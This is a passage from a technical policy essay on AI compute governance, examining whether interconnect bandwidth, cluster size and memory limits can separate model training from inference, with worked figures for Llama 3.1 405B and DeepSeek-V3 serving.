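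*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats capping the bandwidth between chips and fixing the number of chips that can communicate as forms of the same mechanism. The two may be equivalent for preventing large training runs, but they affect serving very differently, because a low cap on every link would rule out tensor parallelism, while a limit on the number of chips would still allow it within the group. The paper predicts modest near-term benefits, which it expects to be eroded later by distributed training and the difficulty of noticing that someone has split a task over several clusters.

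Estimates of how long such mechanisms would take vary with the method. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor next to each AI chip that could control, among other things, which other chips that chip communicates with. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. For mechanisms built into the chip, Ansari, who rates twenty hardware mechanisms for feasibility, cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years until enough of the new chips are in use.

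Ansari adds that nobody has yet published how much performance a chip would lose if another processor inspected everything that enters and leaves it. The loss could be serious for a fixed set of chips. In a fast service, each tensor-parallel exchange has only a few microseconds, so even a short inspection on the links inside the pod would slow every token. Inspecting only the pod's outer connection would reduce performance far less.

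A cheaper starting point would be the counters that already measure traffic on the H100's NVLink and PCIe connections. A manufacturer could add logic that enforces a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined opponent, because the counters are debugging tools that anyone with access to the firmware can reach. He would use it within one country, for companies that cooperate.

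The longer estimates also make it harder to choose a pod size. If a fixed set takes five and a half to eight years to go from first design to wide use, its designers must decide how many chips a replica needs long before anyone has built the models it will run. The adjustable cap is better in this respect.

### Chips that can only serve

A more ambitious proposal is a chip that runs trained models well but is impractical for training. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the mechanisms whose development has to start early. With such chips, a verifier could confirm which chips a data centre contains instead of monitoring what it does. However, the adversary they consider is a well-resourced state, which could take the chips apart, rewrite their software and design new training methods that work around the chips' limitations.

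One way to build a chip that can run models but not train them is to leave out operations that only training needs, but there are few of these. When a training program works backwards through a layer, it multiplies the gradients by the layer's weights and by stored activations. Both steps are matrix multiplications, which are also most of the work in serving a model. The designer could restrict the chip to low-precision numbers, but this would do little to prevent training, since DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit arithmetic. A manufacturer could also build one model's weights permanently into the circuits. Nobody could use that chip to train the model, but its owner would have to buy new hardware for each new model.

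This kind of restriction does not depend on any of the three claims. The chip can have any number of fast links, because the restriction does not rely on limiting them to prevent training. If the restriction worked, the growth of replicas would not undermine it.

The other way is to keep the chip's arithmetic speed and weaken its links to other chips. Amazon has sold something close to this, for commercial reasons. Its Trainium1 chip, for training, and its Inferentia2 chip, for inference, each have two processor cores of the same design, 32 GB of memory and the same memory bandwidth. The main difference is that Trainium1 has four ports for links to other chips and Inferentia2 has two. Amazon's largest Trainium1 server connects 16 chips in a grid, and its largest Inferentia2 server connects 12 in a ring. The standard Trainium1 server connects to other servers at 800 gigabits per second, and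 the Inferentia2 server at 100.

Nothing in the Inferentia2's cores prevents it from training models, but buyers have little reason to use it that way because a better-connected version of the same chip is available. A state that could not buy the better version might accept a slow training run on many Inferentia2s, so a chip that is unattractive for training in an open market may still be unsafe to export under a treaty.

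Amazon kept some of the links between Inferentia2 chips and advertised this fast connection as a way to serve models too large for one chip. Twelve chips together have 384 GB of memory, enough for the 350 GB of weights in a GPT-3-sized model at 16 bits. At about 820 GB/s per chip, they can read all the weights in roughly 36 milliseconds, which would be fast enough for a chatbot if communication between the chips did not add too much time. But the remaining 34 GB can hold the KV cache for only three texts of 2,048 tokens, even fewer than the five-chip replica of the same model can hold.

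SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, judged in December 2024 that neither Inferentia2 nor Trainium1 had been competitive for the largest language models, and blamed weak hardware and poor software. Trainium1 had twice as many ports as Inferentia2 and fared no better, so Inferentia2's fewer links can't be the whole explanation. Amazon then offered a single chip, Trainium2, for both training and inference, and connected up to 64 of them with its fast links. That decision is better evidence of what Amazon thought inference required.

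## How did schemes for detecting training use the assumption?

In Shavit's 2023 scheme, inspectors look for traces of the models that chips have trained. The scheme doesn't limit how fast chips can communicate, and uses link speed mainly to decide which chips it covers. Later proposals used cluster size and network speed more directly, to infer what a cloud customer is doing or to decide which clusters an owner must register.

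### What the inspectors check

The scheme relies on firmware, each chip's built-in software. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the firmware pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of those weights, and saves the hash where the owner can't change it. The timing has to be random, or the owner could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

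The Prover also keeps a transcript of every training run, which contains the data in order, the settings and intermediate weights. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the Prover must produce a transcript that leads to the matching weights. The two sides then repeat parts of the training on a small cluster that both trust, so the Verifier never sees the data or the weights. This step was unfinished in 2023 because nobody had a provably secure way to detect a forged transcript.

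Finally, governments track chips from the factory to their owners, which gives the Verifier a list from which to pick chips at random. Shavit derives how many chips the inspectors must check for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. For a run that lasts a year, his formula comes to roughly

inspections per year ≈ 2.4 × (chips on the list ÷ chips used in the run).

The 2.4 is −ln(0.1), about 2.3, divided by 0.95, which is the chance that a chip has taken at least one snapshot in the past month. The table gives some of his results. The last two rows are projections for larger versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from DeepMind.

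| Training run | H100s needed for one year | Inspections per year, 100,000 chips on the list | Inspections per year, 10 million chips on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM 540B | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla with 280 billion weights | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla with 1 trillion weights | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could detect a run as large as the 280-billion-weight model's anywhere in the world, even if there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

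The scheme does not depend on the links between chips, because the firmware reads each chip's own memory. The weights must pass through that memory whether the gradients travel over NVLink or a home internet connection. The scheme even works for a training run spread over several data centres, if they all use monitored chips.

Shavit's scheme also doesn't need a network test to recognise inference. In a footnote, Shavit calls inference a "particularly straightforward" case, because the firmware can take snapshots of the served weights and the Prover can account for them in much the same way. This works the same whether the replica has two chips or 72.

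### Which chips go on the list

Random inspections only work if the list of chips includes those used in the training run. Shavit limits the list to what he calls "ML chips", such as the H100, whose links carry 900 GB/s, compared with 64 GB/s for the RTX 4090. He explains that training needs the extra bandwidth for tensor parallelism and gradient synchronisation. Developers also prefer data-centre chips because these use less energy for the same work, and because licence terms often forbid using consumer cards in data centres.

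But fast serving also needs tensor parallelism. The 470 MB exchange in the Llama 3.1 405B example takes about 1 millisecond over the H100's links and would take about 15 milliseconds over the RTX 4090's. The definition therefore selects chips that are good for both large-scale training and fast serving.

If serving needs fast links too, the scheme suffers little harm. Many of the listed chips will then be serving models, and their owners will have more snapshots to explain. The scheme suffers much more if training does not need fast links, because a Prover could then train on gaming cards that are not on the list, and no number of inspections of listed chips would reveal it.

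Shavit cites work from 2022 and 2023 suggesting that large-scale training on weakly linked consumer chips might be possible, though much slower and more expensive. He writes that if this became practical for bad actors, governments might have to look for data centres instead of tracking chips, or regulate the high-capacity switches needed to connect the consumer cards. Manufacturers might also be able to retrofit these cards by permanently attaching a processor that does the logging. The scheme also can't monitor older data-centre chips that lack the necessary security features. Together, the unmonitored consumer and older chips limit how small a training run the scheme can reliably detect.

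Extending the list to gaming cards would also change who must accept inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asks whether states could accept a system like Shavit's, given what they have accepted for nuclear weapons. He is cautiously optimistic, and his rough estimates suggest that the direct cost of inspections would be less than that of nuclear inspections, or at most ten times as much. But this assumes that commodity chips offer no loopholes. He also suggests protecting privacy by inspecting data centres rather than households, which would be impossible if the chips of concern were in people's homes.

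Baker leaves open exactly which chips a treaty should cover. He considers only rules on training with very large numbers of specialised chips, and his lessons for AI treaties include no test that uses the links between chips or the size of a cluster to tell training from inference.

### Copied models and exempt chips

Shavit notes that people can run models on consumer graphics cards. After a forbidden training run, anyone with the weights could copy them unnoticed and use the model on cards that nobody monitors. Stopping this through hardware would mean policing how people use their own computers, which he considers "highly unacceptable". He therefore focuses on how developers create models and leaves the spread of finished models to other measures.

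If the remark were wrong, the Verifier would be better off, because anyone who wanted to misuse a large copied model would need monitored chips. FlexGen, the system he cites, supports the remark only for someone willing to wait a long time for each answer. Such a user could still avoid monitored chips, but a group that wanted to run thousands of copies at full speed would have more trouble doing so.

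In another footnote, Shavit discusses chips for education and small-scale research, where complying with the scheme could cost too much. He suggests exempting some of these chips if their "interconnect topology", the pattern of links between them, makes large-scale training impossible. But he leaves open how a Verifier could later confirm that topology. RAND's Fixed Set, published the following year, uses a similar idea.

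The exemption is the part of the scheme most vulnerable to low-communication training, which could combine many exempt groups into one large run. Larger replicas cause a different problem, because a university whose exempt chips can't hold a current model would need a bigger group to study it, and a bigger group is also more useful for training.

### Inferring the workload from the cluster

Shavit found no easy way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or doing unrelated work, such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore have to run without the logging firmware, and his guarantee covers only the chips that the Prover lets the Verifier monitor. Companies that rent out chips know more about how customers use those chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that these companies help regulators by classifying the largest workloads, for example as training or inference.

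The simplest method uses only what the customer has ordered. In 2024, a customer who rented tens of thousands of accelerators on a high-bandwidth network was much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run. The provider also knows how long the customer used the chips, which sets an upper limit on the size of any run. Customers can hardly disguise either fact, because the provider sets up the hardware and bills for it.

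Other clues come from measurements that many providers already make to maintain their systems. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, processor activity is fairly constant during training but usually varies during inference. Large training runs also need high bandwidth between servers, produce recognisable traffic patterns and exchange little data with the internet. A customer could disguise some of these signs, but probably only by making the run less efficient, which is expensive when a run costs tens of millions of dollars.

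The order and the traffic between servers are the clues that depend most on the early assumption. If a large inference service runs on the same fast network as a training run, a provider can't tell them apart by the network's capacity and must rely more on how activity changes over time. The most direct sign of training would be changing weights in memory, since weights change only during training. *Governing Through the Cloud* lists this as a possible measurement but says providers could not yet make it.

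The accuracy of such classification is uncertain. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites classifiers that were 95% accurate on data from more than 3,000 workloads, but they distinguished ten kinds of model, not training from serving. Researchers also ran most of the workloads themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial data centre would have. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The paper also warns that the signs depend on current model designs and training methods, so providers would have to keep updating their classifiers.

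An inspector who counts thousands of chips in a building cannot tell from the count alone whether they are used for training or deployment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that, at large scale, both often require thousands of specialised chips in a high-performance cluster. This is compatible with Claim 1, because a popular service may run hundreds of small replicas side by side.

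Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs or data centres, from satellite images to inspections. They discuss connections between chips, but give no method for using them to tell inference from training. Instead, a treaty might set a "networking limit" for data centres, and chips might automatically report when an owner connects too many of them. They name sophisticated distributed training as one way to evade such reporting. They leave the detection of unauthorised inference to future work, but suggest that hardware licences might detect unauthorised code.

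### A register of clusters

In 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposed a treaty to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. Owners would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and a coalition of states led by the United States and China would monitor what these clusters do. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work together over a network, or if the total bandwidth between their servers is more than 25 gigabits per second.

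MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) sets its limit at 25 gigabits per second, which is slower than the links in AI hardware but faster than almost any home internet connection, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. At this speed, sending the 810 GB of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B would take more than four minutes, far too long for ordinary training.

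Registration applies to both training and serving, so the definition doesn't require telling them apart. But it leaves small clusters unmonitored. Meta ran a copy of Llama 3.1 405B on exactly 16 H100s, so a cluster running one copy of a leading 2024 model would fall just short of requiring registration.

The same MIRI post criticises the definition for leaving a gap in enforcement. An evader could secretly collect thousands of chips, divide them into groups below the limit, and have each group compute gradients on different data. The treaty forbids this because the chips would be working together over a network. But if inspectors found one group, its owner could deny any connection to the others.

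A member of the team reviewed the research on distributed training and built a simulator to find out how serious this gap was. The simulator models networks of many small groups, including ones that split a model's layers over the internet, and estimates how good the resulting models would be. These estimates extrapolate from published experiments to runs larger than anyone had attempted, so they don't show that such a run would succeed. The team still found them worrying enough to change the definition.

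The team kept the 25-gigabit threshold and added a limit on memory. A cluster must now also be registered if its accelerators have more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many groups of chips.

The memory limit matters for the older A100, which has about a third of the H100's computing power but can have the same 80 GB of memory. Under the original definition, an unregistered group could have contained 50 A100s with 4,000 GB of memory in total. Three such groups could have held everything needed to train one replica of Llama 3.1 405B. With the memory limit, a group can have only 16 A100s, so the same replica would need seven groups, and more of its traffic would cross the internet.

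MIRI does not expect the new limit to be enough by itself. A secret network would need tens of thousands of groups, each with technicians to set up and maintain it, and the treaty would protect and reward anyone who reported the network. States would also track most existing chips from the start and could demand inspections of suspicious sites, where network traffic might reveal links to other groups.

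Unlike the bandwidth threshold, the memory limit also restricts unregistered serving. Fifty A100s could have held a model with well over a trillion weights at 16 bits each, whereas 1,280 GB can hold at most 640 billion, and fewer once the KV cache takes up some of the memory. Anyone serving a larger model from one unregistered site must store its weights at lower precision or offload some of them, which is slow.

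## How was the traffic gap turned into a bandwidth limit?

In an appendix to their 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart calculated how slow a connection would have to be to stop groups of chips from training a model together while still letting each group serve one. They arrived at 1 megabit per second (125 KB/s) for a group of 128 H100s, slower than most home internet connections. They offered this number only as a demonstration, but theirs is the most detailed early calculation to use the assumption. Their institute, MIRI, kept the idea in its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which lists limits on the bandwidth and delay between chips as a way to tell permitted inference from prohibited training.

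Scher and Thiergart wanted a test that works without access to code. If inspectors tried to recognise training from a chip's power draw or level of activity, a state could disguise these signs by training about 20% more slowly, which Scher and Thiergart think it could tolerate. With a slow connection, the operator only has to show that its chips could not have taken part in a large training run, rather than show what they did.

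A bandwidth limit also avoids a problem with declared workloads. Training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that nominally takes 10²⁵ operations may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could overstate how much it repeats and use the spare operations for secret work. If the chips can't exchange gradients fast enough for training, inspectors don't need to account for every operation.

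### A pod with a switch

The design resembles RAND's Fixed Set but works with chips already in use. The operator arranges the chips in pods of 128, with fast links inside each pod. All traffic between a pod and the outside goes through a network device with a physical switch, which has a slow setting of about 1 megabit per second and a normal setting of, for example, 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors visit at random times, and security cameras record the switches and cables between visits. Inspectors would also have to monitor the supply of network equipment, in case a cable approved as slow is secretly fast.

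An operator might add a hidden connection. Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment in which researchers efficiently trained a model with 1 billion weights over 500-megabit connections, a speed a 5G phone can reach. A concealed radio transmitter could therefore get around the limit, so they suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They consider such security problems solvable and estimate that the whole system would take less than two years to develop.

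Because the limit is in the network equipment, not the chips, a government could remove it as quickly as it installed it. This would be convenient if large training runs became safe. But a new government could also abandon the treaty, as the United States abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran, and soon have its chips ready for training.

### How much traffic training needs

Scher and Thiergart based their calculation on Llama 3.1 405B. To test whether the gap between training and serving traffic would remain under unfavourable assumptions, they used a low estimate for training and a high one for serving.

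Scher and Thiergart made their pods the same size as Meta's training replicas, so each pod holds one replica and has to exchange gradients with the others. With two-byte gradients, about 810 GB must leave the pod at every step, and the same amount must come back. (Scher and Thiergart give 812 GB.)

This is a low estimate for two reasons. It assumes that a central server collects and averages the gradients, but common methods require more traffic per replica. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports that Meta exchanged gradients at four bytes each to keep training stable, which doubles the traffic.

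The required bandwidth depends on how long a step takes. Each replica processed 16 texts of 8,192 tokens per step, or 131,072 tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight, and Meta's chips achieved about 400 trillion operations per second. A step therefore takes

131,072 × 6 × 405 billion ÷ (128 × 400 trillion) ≈ 6.2 seconds.

As a check, Scher and Thiergart calculated how long the whole run would take at this speed. All the replicas together processed 16 million tokens per step, so the run's 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 70 days. Meta's run reportedly took about 60 days, which is close enough for this purpose.

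Sending 812 GB every 6.2 seconds takes 131 GB/s in each direction. Three 400-gigabit ports could carry this much on average, and every chip in Meta's cluster had a 400-gigabit connection. Removing most of a pod's cables would therefore not be enough to prevent training. The remaining connection has to be far slower than ordinary data-centre equipment.

### How much traffic serving needs

Meta's serving replica of 16 H100s could read about 5,000 prompt tokens per second. A pod of 128 chips could hold eight such replicas, which together could read about 40,000 tokens per second, or about 85 KB/s at 17 bits per token.

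The replica generated answers more slowly, at about 1,000 tokens per second, so a pod that only wrote answers would send out 17 KB/s. Scher and Thiergart used the higher figure, as if the pod spent all its time reading prompts and replied to each with a single token. They also checked training, during which a pod reads 131,072 tokens every 6.2 seconds, or 45 KB/s, about half their estimate for serving.

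By these figures, a pod needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth for training as for serving.

### Setting the limit at one megabit

A state that wanted to evade the limit would use a low-communication method such as DiLoCo, in which each replica takes many training steps by itself before it exchanges data with the others. The operator can also compress that data. Scher and Thiergart assumed that the replicas exchange data 100 times less often and send 100 times less each time. Each pod then sends 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s, which is 10,000 times less than in ordinary training.

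The experiments behind this assumption used much smaller models. A model with 150 million weights did about as well as in ordinary training when its replicas exchanged data only every 500 steps. A model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse than normal with exchanges every 125 steps. The evidence for compression came from fine-tuning, not from training from scratch. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that multiplying the reductions from less frequent exchanges and compression is imprecise, and they call the adjustment "a large source of error", but they think a 10,000-fold reduction is probably achievable.

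They then chose a limit of 125 KB/s in each direction, to slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold while leaving enough bandwidth for serving.

| Traffic in one direction, per pod | Rate | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s | about 1 million |
| Low-communication training | 13.1 MB/s | 105 |
| Proposed limit | 125 KB/s | 1 |
| Reading prompts | 85 KB/s | 0.68 |
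| Writing answers | 17 KB/s | 0.14 |

Accounting for low-communication training shrinks the gap between training and serving traffic from a factor of 1.5 million to about 150. The limit is about 100 times lower than the training estimate but only 1.5 times higher than the serving estimate. It would still slow training about tenfold if the training estimate were ten times too high, but it would slow an operator that was following the rules if the serving estimate were only two times too low.

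The limit also makes it hard to start serving a model, because loading Llama's weights into a pod at 125 KB/s would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest letting the operator occasionally turn the switch to the fast setting, for example once every 48 hours, but they leave the details to later work.

These details matter because a full set of uncompressed gradients could leave the pod within seconds while the switch was on the fast setting. The pods could then synchronise every two days without using the slow connection. At 6.2 seconds per step, that would be about 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than in the experiments above, but an evader might still find some use for such infrequent exchanges. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) notes that loading a model is one-way traffic. A switch that speeds up only incoming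 data would therefore let the operator load a model without also letting gradients out quickly.

### Splitting one model across many pods

An evader could also use pipeline parallelism between pods, so that the pods pass on activations instead of gradients for all the weights. In Llama 3.1 405B, a token's activations take up about 15,000 times as much space as the 17-bit number that identifies the token. This gap is still large, but much smaller than the original factor of 1.5 million.

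Scher and Thiergart imagine an operator that claims to be serving models on 128 pods, each with 128 H100s. In fact it is training one enormous model, 128 times as deep as Llama, with one section in each pod. They assume that the operator has made the model unusually narrow to reduce traffic, so that each token has only 5,000 activations. At 16 bits per activation, the connection between two pods can carry

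1,000,000 ÷ (5,000 × 16) = 12.5 tokens per second.

Even if compression and other tricks made training 100 times faster, the operator could train on only 1,250 tokens per second. Meta trained Llama on about 2.6 million tokens per second. At 1,250 tokens per second, training on Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens would take almost 400 years.

This check is less reassuring for future models. A model's width tends to grow much more slowly than its total size, so traffic between pods would rise only modestly as models grew. Sparse models might also allow much more compression of the activations.

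Scher and Thiergart also worry that an operator could misstate how many texts it is processing, for example by claiming to serve 16,000 texts at once while training on one at a time. The amount of traffic would be about the same, because 16,000 tokens at 17 bits each take up roughly as much space as the activations for one token of Llama. This could fool an inspector who measured only the amount of data, but the operator would gain little, since the bandwidth limit would still hold the training run to a few tokens per second.

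### Which of the three claims does the design need?

Scher and Thiergart write that a replica needs roughly as many chips as it takes to hold the model in memory, "around ten chips" for some of the best models of 2024. But they add that tensor parallelism and larger pods, perhaps of around 128 chips, make serving much more efficient. So they had already given up the strict form of Claim 1, that a few chips are enough. Their design needs only the weaker claim that an efficient replica fits in a pod too small for a large training run.

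Scher and Thiergart took the number 128 from Meta's training set-up, not from any measurement of serving. A pod can therefore hold everything needed to train a copy of Llama, and the limit does nothing to stop training inside the pod. Repeating Meta's run on a single pod would take about 25 years, but smaller runs are possible. Shavit estimates that GPT-3 would take ten H100s a year to train, which implies that one pod could do it in about a month. Scher and Thiergart accept this, since they want to prevent only large runs. But because pods can be used for training, designers can't simply make them much bigger to allow for larger models.

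The design does not depend on Claim 2. Scher and Thiergart mention another use for the limit that works only if Claim 2 is false. A treaty could prevent the serving of very large models by requiring pods of just four chips with slow connections between them.

For example, Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per weight needs three pods of four H100s. Each token's activations take up 32.8 KB, so a 1-megabit-per-second connection could carry fewer than four tokens per second across all users, and a 1,000-token prompt would take more than four minutes to cross from one pod to the next. One person willing to wait could still use the model, but no company could run a popular service this way. Inspectors would have trouble choosing the pod size, because a small model working on long texts can need as much memory as a large model working on short ones. An operator could ask for bigger pods to run the small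 model and then use them to run the large one.

The whole main design depends on Claim 3, that separate replicas hardly need to communicate. An operator that uses separate replicas for prefill and decode has to put both in the same pod, because Llama's KV cache for a single token, about half a megabyte, would take four seconds to cross the slow connection.

### How reliable are the serving figures?

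Scher and Thiergart name their extrapolation from 16 chips to 128 as a major source of error. They assumed each chip in a large pod processes as many tokens as each chip in Meta's small replica. Chips in a larger group may process more, but in 2024 there was little public data about large serving clusters. They thought their figure was high enough in one respect, because various blog posts reported lower speeds for Llama than Meta had.

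Meta's results suggest that the margin was too small. A pod has room for 16 copies of the 8-bit version of Llama. With each copy running up to 50% faster, the pod could process about 120,000 prompt tokens per second, or 255 KB/s at 17 bits per token, which is twice the proposed limit.

Scher and Thiergart foresaw that lower precision and similar techniques would increase traffic, and suggested giving smaller pods to operators that want to serve more tokens per chip. An operator could also compress the text, because 17 bits per token is deliberately wasteful. They thought less than one bit per token might be enough, which would let all the prompts for the 8-bit version fit into 15 KB/s.

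The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a service for DeepSeek's large sparse model on 96 H100s. With 2,000-token prompts, the service processed 52,300 prompt tokens per second per eight-chip server. Per chip, that is more than 20 times Scher and Thiergart's estimate. A sparse model can be this fast because each token uses only a small part of the model's weights. If all 16 servers in a pod processed prompts at this rate, the pod would take in 1.8 MB/s, about 14 times the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's recalculation for a similar model gives 1.4 MB/s for a group of 72 GPUs.

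A verifier could raise the limit to 1.8 MB/s, but the low-communication run in the Llama example would then be only about seven times slower than with no limit. Compressing the tokens would be better, since it reduces serving traffic without making training easier.

Images and video are harder to fit through the connection. A 1 MB image takes eight seconds to leave a pod at 125 KB/s, so the pod's 128 chips could deliver only 450 images per hour. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to deal with this. They suggest restricting many pods to text and watching the others more closely, or compressing the files at the pod's edge, which they think could be quite difficult. A limit that is strict only on outgoing data would let users send images to a model that replies in text. It would still hinder training, because each pod has to send out its gradients.

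A change in training methods could cause a more basic problem for the limit. Developers may come to use most of their computing power to generate synthetic data with models, and only a small part to adjust weights to fit it. The pods could generate that data as ordinary inference and send it out as text, so the limit would slow only the final step of adjusting the weights.

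## How many chips and how much bandwidth does a large sparse model use today?

In 2025, DeepSeek generated answers with its V3 model on groups of 144 chips, while Meta had used 16 for a copy of Llama 3.1 405B. The main reason for the difference is that V3 is sparse and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. V3 doesn't need the extra chips to hold its weights, which take up less memory at 8 bits each than Llama's do at 16 bits. A sparse model like V3 can run on a few chips, but it is usually cheaper to serve on many, which then exchange data in almost every layer.

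### Why sparse models favour many chips

Serving many requests together makes decode more efficient for any model, but a sparse model needs far more requests to get the same benefit. With 256 requests in progress, a dense model applies every weight to 256 tokens per step. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to one shared expert and eight of its 256 routed experts. A routed expert therefore receives an average of eight tokens per step, but its chip still has to read the whole expert. For the routed experts to average 256 tokens each, the operator needs 8,192 requests in progress. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also cites the need for a large enough batch per expert as the reason for spreading the experts over 32 chips in prefill.

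The experts also take up memory that the KV cache could use. The SGLang Team calls the expert weights a significant bottleneck and relieves it by spreading them over more chips.

DeepSeek's totals imply that each expert has about 2.6 billion weights, summed over all layers. The rest of the model, mainly attention, has about 14 billion, and every token uses it. Usually, each chip has its own copy of these shared parts and handles attention for its own requests, while the operator divides the experts among the chips. The table compares DeepSeek's 144 chips with 16 chips, which fill two eight-chip servers, the fewest that can hold V3. It assumes 80 GB per chip and texts of 8,192 tokens, and ignores working memory.

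| | 16 chips | 144 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on each chip, with the shared one | 17 | 3 |
| Weights on each chip | 57 GB | 22 GB |
| Memory left for the KV cache | 23 GB | 58 GB |
| Texts per chip | 39 | 101 |
| Tokens for each copy of an expert, per step | about 20 | about 400 |

As in the GPT-3 example, a step takes about the same time in both groups if memory bandwidth is the limit. Each chip in the large group then produces 2.6 times as many tokens, before any loss to communication.

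Prefill needs fewer chips. Operators usually process prompts in chunks of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink*). A single chunk of 8,192 tokens gives each V3 expert 256 tokens.

### One token's trip to its experts

After a chip finishes the attention step for one token in a layer of V3, a small network called the router scores the experts and picks eight. In the dispatch step, the chip sends a copy of the token's activations to every chip that holds one of those experts, usually at 8 bits per number. Each expert processes the tokens that have arrived from the whole group. In the combine step, the expert chips send their results back at 16 bits per number, and the original chip adds them up, giving more weight to the experts that the router scored higher. The next layer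 starts with a new choice of experts. V3 runs dispatch and combine in 58 of its 61 layers, so every token needs 116 exchanges, one after another.

In NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack of 72 chips connected by NVLink, a chip can write directly into another chip's memory at 900 GB/s. Li and colleagues at NVIDIA use these direct writes to save time. Each chip sets aside a region of memory for every other chip in the group, so a sender can deliver tokens without first sending a count. If a chip holds two of a token's experts, it receives the token only once. Data leaving the rack must go through a network card that carries 100 GB/s in each direction.

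Bandwidth hardly matters when chips exchange few tokens at once. With one token on each of eight chips, sending the data at full link speed would take less than a microsecond. Dispatch and combine together took 17.4 microseconds with Li and colleagues' program and 47.9 with DeepEP, DeepSeek's own communication library. Most of this time is spent on coordination, because a chip must check that the data it needs has arrived. With 4,096 tokens per chip, the transfers took most of the time and used about 70% of the bandwidth.

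The whole group also has to wait for its slowest chip. Li and colleagues simulated requests that favour certain experts. In the most uneven case, with 1,024 tokens per chip, the busiest chip had up to 1.9 times its normal share of the work, and the layer took 50 to 70% longer. Operators therefore keep extra copies of popular experts. DeepSeek planned 32 copies for V3's prefill groups and adjusted the selection about every ten minutes. vLLM's developers warn that a single long prompt can delay an entire group, which is one reason to run prefill and decode on separate chips.

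### How fast must the links be?

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, calculate how quickly V3 could generate text over different links. In each layer, a token's 7,168 activations travel to nine experts, counting the shared one. They take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. This comes to

(1 + 2) bytes × 7,168 × 9 ≈ 194 KB per layer,

or about 12 MB over 61 layers. For comparison, eight chips that run a GPT-3-sized model with tensor parallelism send about 66 MB between them for every token.

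Zhao and colleagues imagine one expert on each chip and 32 tokens per chip at a time. With a 400-gigabit port, which carries 50 GB/s, dispatch and combine take about 121 microseconds per layer. The chips work on two batches in alternation, computing for one while the other is in transit. Even if the computing takes no longer than the communication, each layer then lasts for two such periods, and a token takes

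61 × 2 × 121 microseconds ≈ 14.8 milliseconds.

The table gives this result and the one for NVL72's links. The first row applies the same formula to a 1-gigabit connection, which was fast enough for Petals.

| Link per chip, each direction | Dispatch and combine, per layer | Time per token | Highest speed per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 GB/s (1 Gbit/s) | 48 ms | 5.9 s | 0.2 tokens/s |
| 50 GB/s (400 Gbit/s) | 121 µs | 14.8 ms | 67 tokens/s |
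| 900 GB/s (NVL72) | 6.7 µs | 0.82 ms | about 1,200 tokens/s |

Zhao and colleagues call the last figure purely theoretical. It leaves out the fixed time needed for coordination, which Li and colleagues later measured. For a somewhat smaller model with 16 tokens per chip, their dispatch and combine took 21 microseconds instead of 6.7. Including that time in the formula lowers the ceiling to about 380 tokens per second.

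At 67 tokens per second, text appears faster than most people can read it, so a sparse model doesn't need NVLink between servers, though it does need a good data-centre network. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek's production service used such a network, 400-gigabit InfiniBand, to connect its H800 servers, and each decode chip produced an average of 1,850 tokens per second, or 14,800 per eight-chip server. At 12 MB per token, each chip would have sent about 22 GB/s. The true figure was probably a little lower, because every chip had its own copy of the shared expert and some tokens stayed within a server.

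Scher and Thiergart calculate that ordinary gradient synchronisation for Llama needs only about 1 GB/s per chip. DeepSeek's chips exchanged roughly 20 times as much for inference alone. Claim 2, that the chips of a replica need only low-bandwidth links, is therefore false for this kind of service, even at the modest speeds of 2025.

Faster services need more bandwidth. Li and colleagues cite DeepSeek's published figures for its newer V4.1-Flash model, which generates about 250 tokens per second for each user while each chip handles 64 requests. The program predicts three tokens ahead for each request and checks them all in one step, so each chip processes 256 tokens per step. In Li and colleagues' number formats, a token that goes to six chips causes 93 KB of traffic per layer, or 3.7 MB over the model's 40 layers. Even if every prediction is right, the chips must complete 62 steps per second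 to reach this speed. Each chip then sends about 60 GB/s on average, which is more than a 400-gigabit port can carry but only 7% of what NVL72's links can.

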